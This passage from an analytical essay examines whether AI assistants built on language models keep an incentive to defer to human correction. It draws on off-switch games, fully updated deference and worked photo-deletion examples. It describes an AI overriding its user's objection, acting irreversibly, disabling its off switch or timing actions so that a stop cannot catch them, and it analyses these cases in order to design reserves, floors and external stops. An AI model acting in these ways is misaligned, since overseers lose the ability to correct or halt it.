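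The ceiling disappears completely only in the limit of perfect consistency, which matters when the prior is badly wrong. I calculated the following figures from the paper's formulas, with the robot's tendency to slip set as in its plots. With a prior of 0.3 and a fairly consistent human ($\lambda = 5$ in the Boltzmann model), the pragmatic robot reaches a belief of 93%, while the literal robot can't exceed 46%. With a prior of 0.01, the same human gets the pragmatic robot only to about 2%. To get it above 50%, she would need a $\lambda$ of about 270, which is more consistent than any real person. She would have to choose correctly 99 times in 100 between moves whose expected rewards differ by 0.017, where a correct block is worth 1.

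A robot may also assume the human is teaching when she isn't, a danger that Milli and Dragan identified. Suppose people ignore the robot and 30% of them want the first shape. The literal robot fails all of these people, so its error rate is 30%. The pragmatic robot fails the half of the others who happen to use the side, so its error rate is 35%. If only 10% want the first shape, the rates are 10% and 45%. Lazarski and Fisac's answer is that pragmatic reading makes the robot more responsive to the human whether or not its model of her is accurate. The people whom the pragmatic robot fails could have avoided the error by placing the block on top, while those whom the literal robot fails could have done nothing to avoid it. That is a good argument for corrigibility, but it depends on people learning the convention.

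The example has two exact goals, a known payoff table and two possible moves. It involves no language model, so applying its results to one requires further argument.

The ceiling should usually be much higher in conversation. It comes from the small ratio between a move's likelihoods under the two goals. If a signal is at most $r$ times as probable under the true goal as under the alternative, it can raise the true goal's probability above one half only if the prior was above $1/(1+r)$. For blocks, $r$ is 2 and the threshold is one third. For a request with a ratio of 64, like the one for the red key in the CLIPS example, the threshold is 1.5%, and the user can also speak again. Tempering the scores guards against bad likelihoods but makes a bad prior harder to correct, because an exponent of 0.5 reduces the ratio of 64 to 8 and raises the threshold to 11%.

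Pragmatic reading probably carries over less well. In the block game, a move signals the same shape whatever the robot's prior, so the human doesn't need to know what the robot believes. In conversation, the most useful words depend on which goals the assistant has listed, and the user can't see the list. Pragmatic reading also can't help with a goal that isn't on the list.

### Fully updated deference

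Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher, raised a more general objection called *fully updated deference*. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn about $U$ from the human's decision. Once it expects to learn nothing more from her, it no longer has that reason to wait, and it acts on its best estimate even if she objects.

The robot can lose its incentive to defer even when it is uncertain about $U$. It may regard the human's decision as unrelated to $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting is then worth a weighted average of acting and switching off, which can't beat the better of the two. The robot may also have another source of information about $U$. Suppose the photo assistant can learn the user's goal by reading her old messages, which lowers the payoff by 0.1, or by asking her, which lowers it by 1. Reading is worth 9.9 and asking is worth 9, so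 it reads. If the message it finds was about a different phone, the assistant becomes sure of the wrong goal and sees nothing to gain by checking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

One reply is that an assistant that has learned everything relevant should act without deferring, since the human could only confirm its choice or make a mistake. The results of Garber and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues support this, but only if the model is correct. Carey answers that people want an off switch for when the model is wrong. An assistant that has fully updated within a wrong model is just as confident as one whose model is right.

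Another reply is that learning about a person never ends. In the open-universe game of Ma and colleagues, a person's goals can change at every step, so old evidence becomes less reliable. Suppose the photo assistant is certain of C today but assigns a 2% chance to the user wanting an archive instead within a week. If it waits a week before deleting, the expected harm is 2, which is greater than the penalty for asking. A model of changing goals would therefore keep giving the assistant a reason to defer. However, GOOD doesn't compute such probabilities, and the designer would have to choose the rate of change.

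A designer can also accept the objection and supplement uncertainty with a stop that works whatever the assistant believes. The objection looks sound for an advanced system that could evade such a stop, and changing goals only weaken it. Present assistants are far from learning everything about their users. More immediately, an overconfident prior can remove their reason to defer at the first turn, when they have learned almost nothing.

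### The assumptions one by one

The case for deference rests on five assumptions, and a language model affects each of them differently.

| Assumption | With a language model inside | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human knows the reward | Survives by construction, apart from the payoffs | Pessimistic payoffs for irreversible actions |
| Both players know the prior | Lost | Showing the user the belief |
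| The true goal is in the candidate set | Holds for closed lists, lost in open conversation | A reserve of probability for unlisted goals |
| The likelihood is correct | Approximate for ordinary remarks, unknown for objections | A stop outside the inference |
| Planning follows the belief | Survives by construction if code chooses the action | Code that chooses among proposed actions |

The explicit layer has no goal of its own. It scores each action by its worth under each candidate goal, so deleting the photos has value only if a candidate goal favors it. But the payoffs still have to come from somewhere, including the −100 for deleting photos that the user wanted to keep. If a language model rates that loss at −10, and the loss under B at −4, the expected harm drops from 62 to 6.2 under the original prior, and is 0.05 under the overconfident belief. This is a mild version of Carey's faulty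 reward, and it is easier to guard against than a wrong prior because a designer can list the few irreversible actions and set their payoffs by hand.

The basic off-switch argument still works without the common prior, since a user can refuse a deletion without knowing how probable the assistant thought it was. Pedagogy generally does need the common prior, because a user has to know what the assistant currently believes to correct it efficiently. An explicit list lets the assistant tell the user what it believes, for example "I'm 99% sure you want everything deleted."

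A missing goal is the most serious failure, because it removes the assistant's incentive to defer and nothing in the assistant's belief shows that this has happened. GOOD's results on quiz questions suggest that this failure may also be common. The signs of a poor fit described earlier help only if, before the assistant acts, the user says something that fits none of the listed goals.

The likelihood matters most at the moment of correction. Suppose the assistant holds the overconfident belief of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.993, and the user says "Stop!" as it prepares to delete. If a language model gives that word a probability of 0.9 under A and B and 0.02 under C, the belief in C falls to 76%, deletion becomes worth −10.3, and the assistant gives it up. But the model might reason that people often hesitate before deleting photos they really do want gone, and give the word a probability of 0.6 under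 C. The belief in C then stays at 99%, the expected harm is 0.78, and the assistant goes ahead without checking. (The probabilities are invented.)

The word only has to be about twice as probable under A and B as under C for the assistant to pause, because the possible loss is so large. If the list contained only C, the assistant would not pause, whatever the likelihood.

As for the last assumption, the incentive to defer exists only if something calculates it. REVOIR's code calculates it, while CLIPS has no option to wait for approval. GOOD leaves the choice to a language model, which might defer because it was trained to be cautious or go ahead because it was trained to be helpful. The off-switch result would not explain either choice.

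### Reserves, floors and stops

A designer can protect deference when a goal is missing from the list by reserving some probability for the "none of these" entry described earlier, and assuming that an irreversible action would be as bad under that entry as under the worst listed goal. With 98% on C and 2% on "none of these", the expected harm of deleting is 2, so the assistant waits.

If the assistant updates the reserve by Bayes' rule like any other entry, the reserve may become too small to prevent a deletion. One remark that is four times as probable under C as under the unlisted goal cuts it to 0.5%, and the assistant deletes. A designer can prevent this with a floor, by having the code restore the reserve to 2% after every update, though the assistant's beliefs are then no longer strictly coherent. But with only a floor, the assistant would never stop asking, because even after the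 user answers "Yes, delete everything", the reserve returns to 2% and the expected harm returns to 2. The designer therefore also needs a separate record of what the user has authorised, so that after a clear "yes" to a particular deletion the assistant carries it out without asking again.

Such a floor adds few extra questions if the payoffs are sensible. For an action that would lose at most 5, a reserve of 2% adds at most 0.1 to the expected harm, so the assistant archives without asking. Only actions with large possible losses trigger the extra question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made its help less valuable, especially when it had many actions to choose from. If a language-model prior is overconfident, a small floor may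 therefore improve both safety and usefulness, while a large one would increase safety but reduce usefulness.

Unlike a floor, a stop outside the inference doesn't leave the decision to a calculation that could be wrong. In most of these systems, a language model or a planner proposes an action and ordinary code carries it out. That code can halt as soon as the user presses a button, before any model interprets the press. It can then pass the press to the belief update as evidence, so the assistant also learns from it. This comes close to Carey's small verified module.

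Carey's warning about routing around the stop still applies. An assistant that plans several steps ahead might reduce interruptions by deleting the photos at three in the morning, or faster than anyone can react. The planners described earlier mostly look one step ahead and have this option only if a designer provides it, but better planners would have it anyway. A stop also can't undo a finished deletion. Moving photos to a bin for 30 days gives the user time to object and greatly reduces the loss from a mistake, whatever the assistant believes.

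How these systems respond to a stop signal is still an open question. The published experiments on CLIPS, GOOD, OPEN, BED-LLM and the web-shopping system don't include one, although a test on some other system may exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments on REVOIR and AssistanceZero, where the assistants learned from corrections, but neither gave the assistant a strong wrong belief that the correction had to overcome.

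Researchers could test this directly with few resources. They could set the stored prior on the user's true goal to values from 50% down to zero, let the assistant begin an irreversible action in a simulator, and have the user object in words. They would mainly measure how often the assistant continues at each prior. They could then repeat the test with the true goal missing from the list, and with a way for the assistant to finish the action before the user can respond, to see whether the failures derived here occur in practice.
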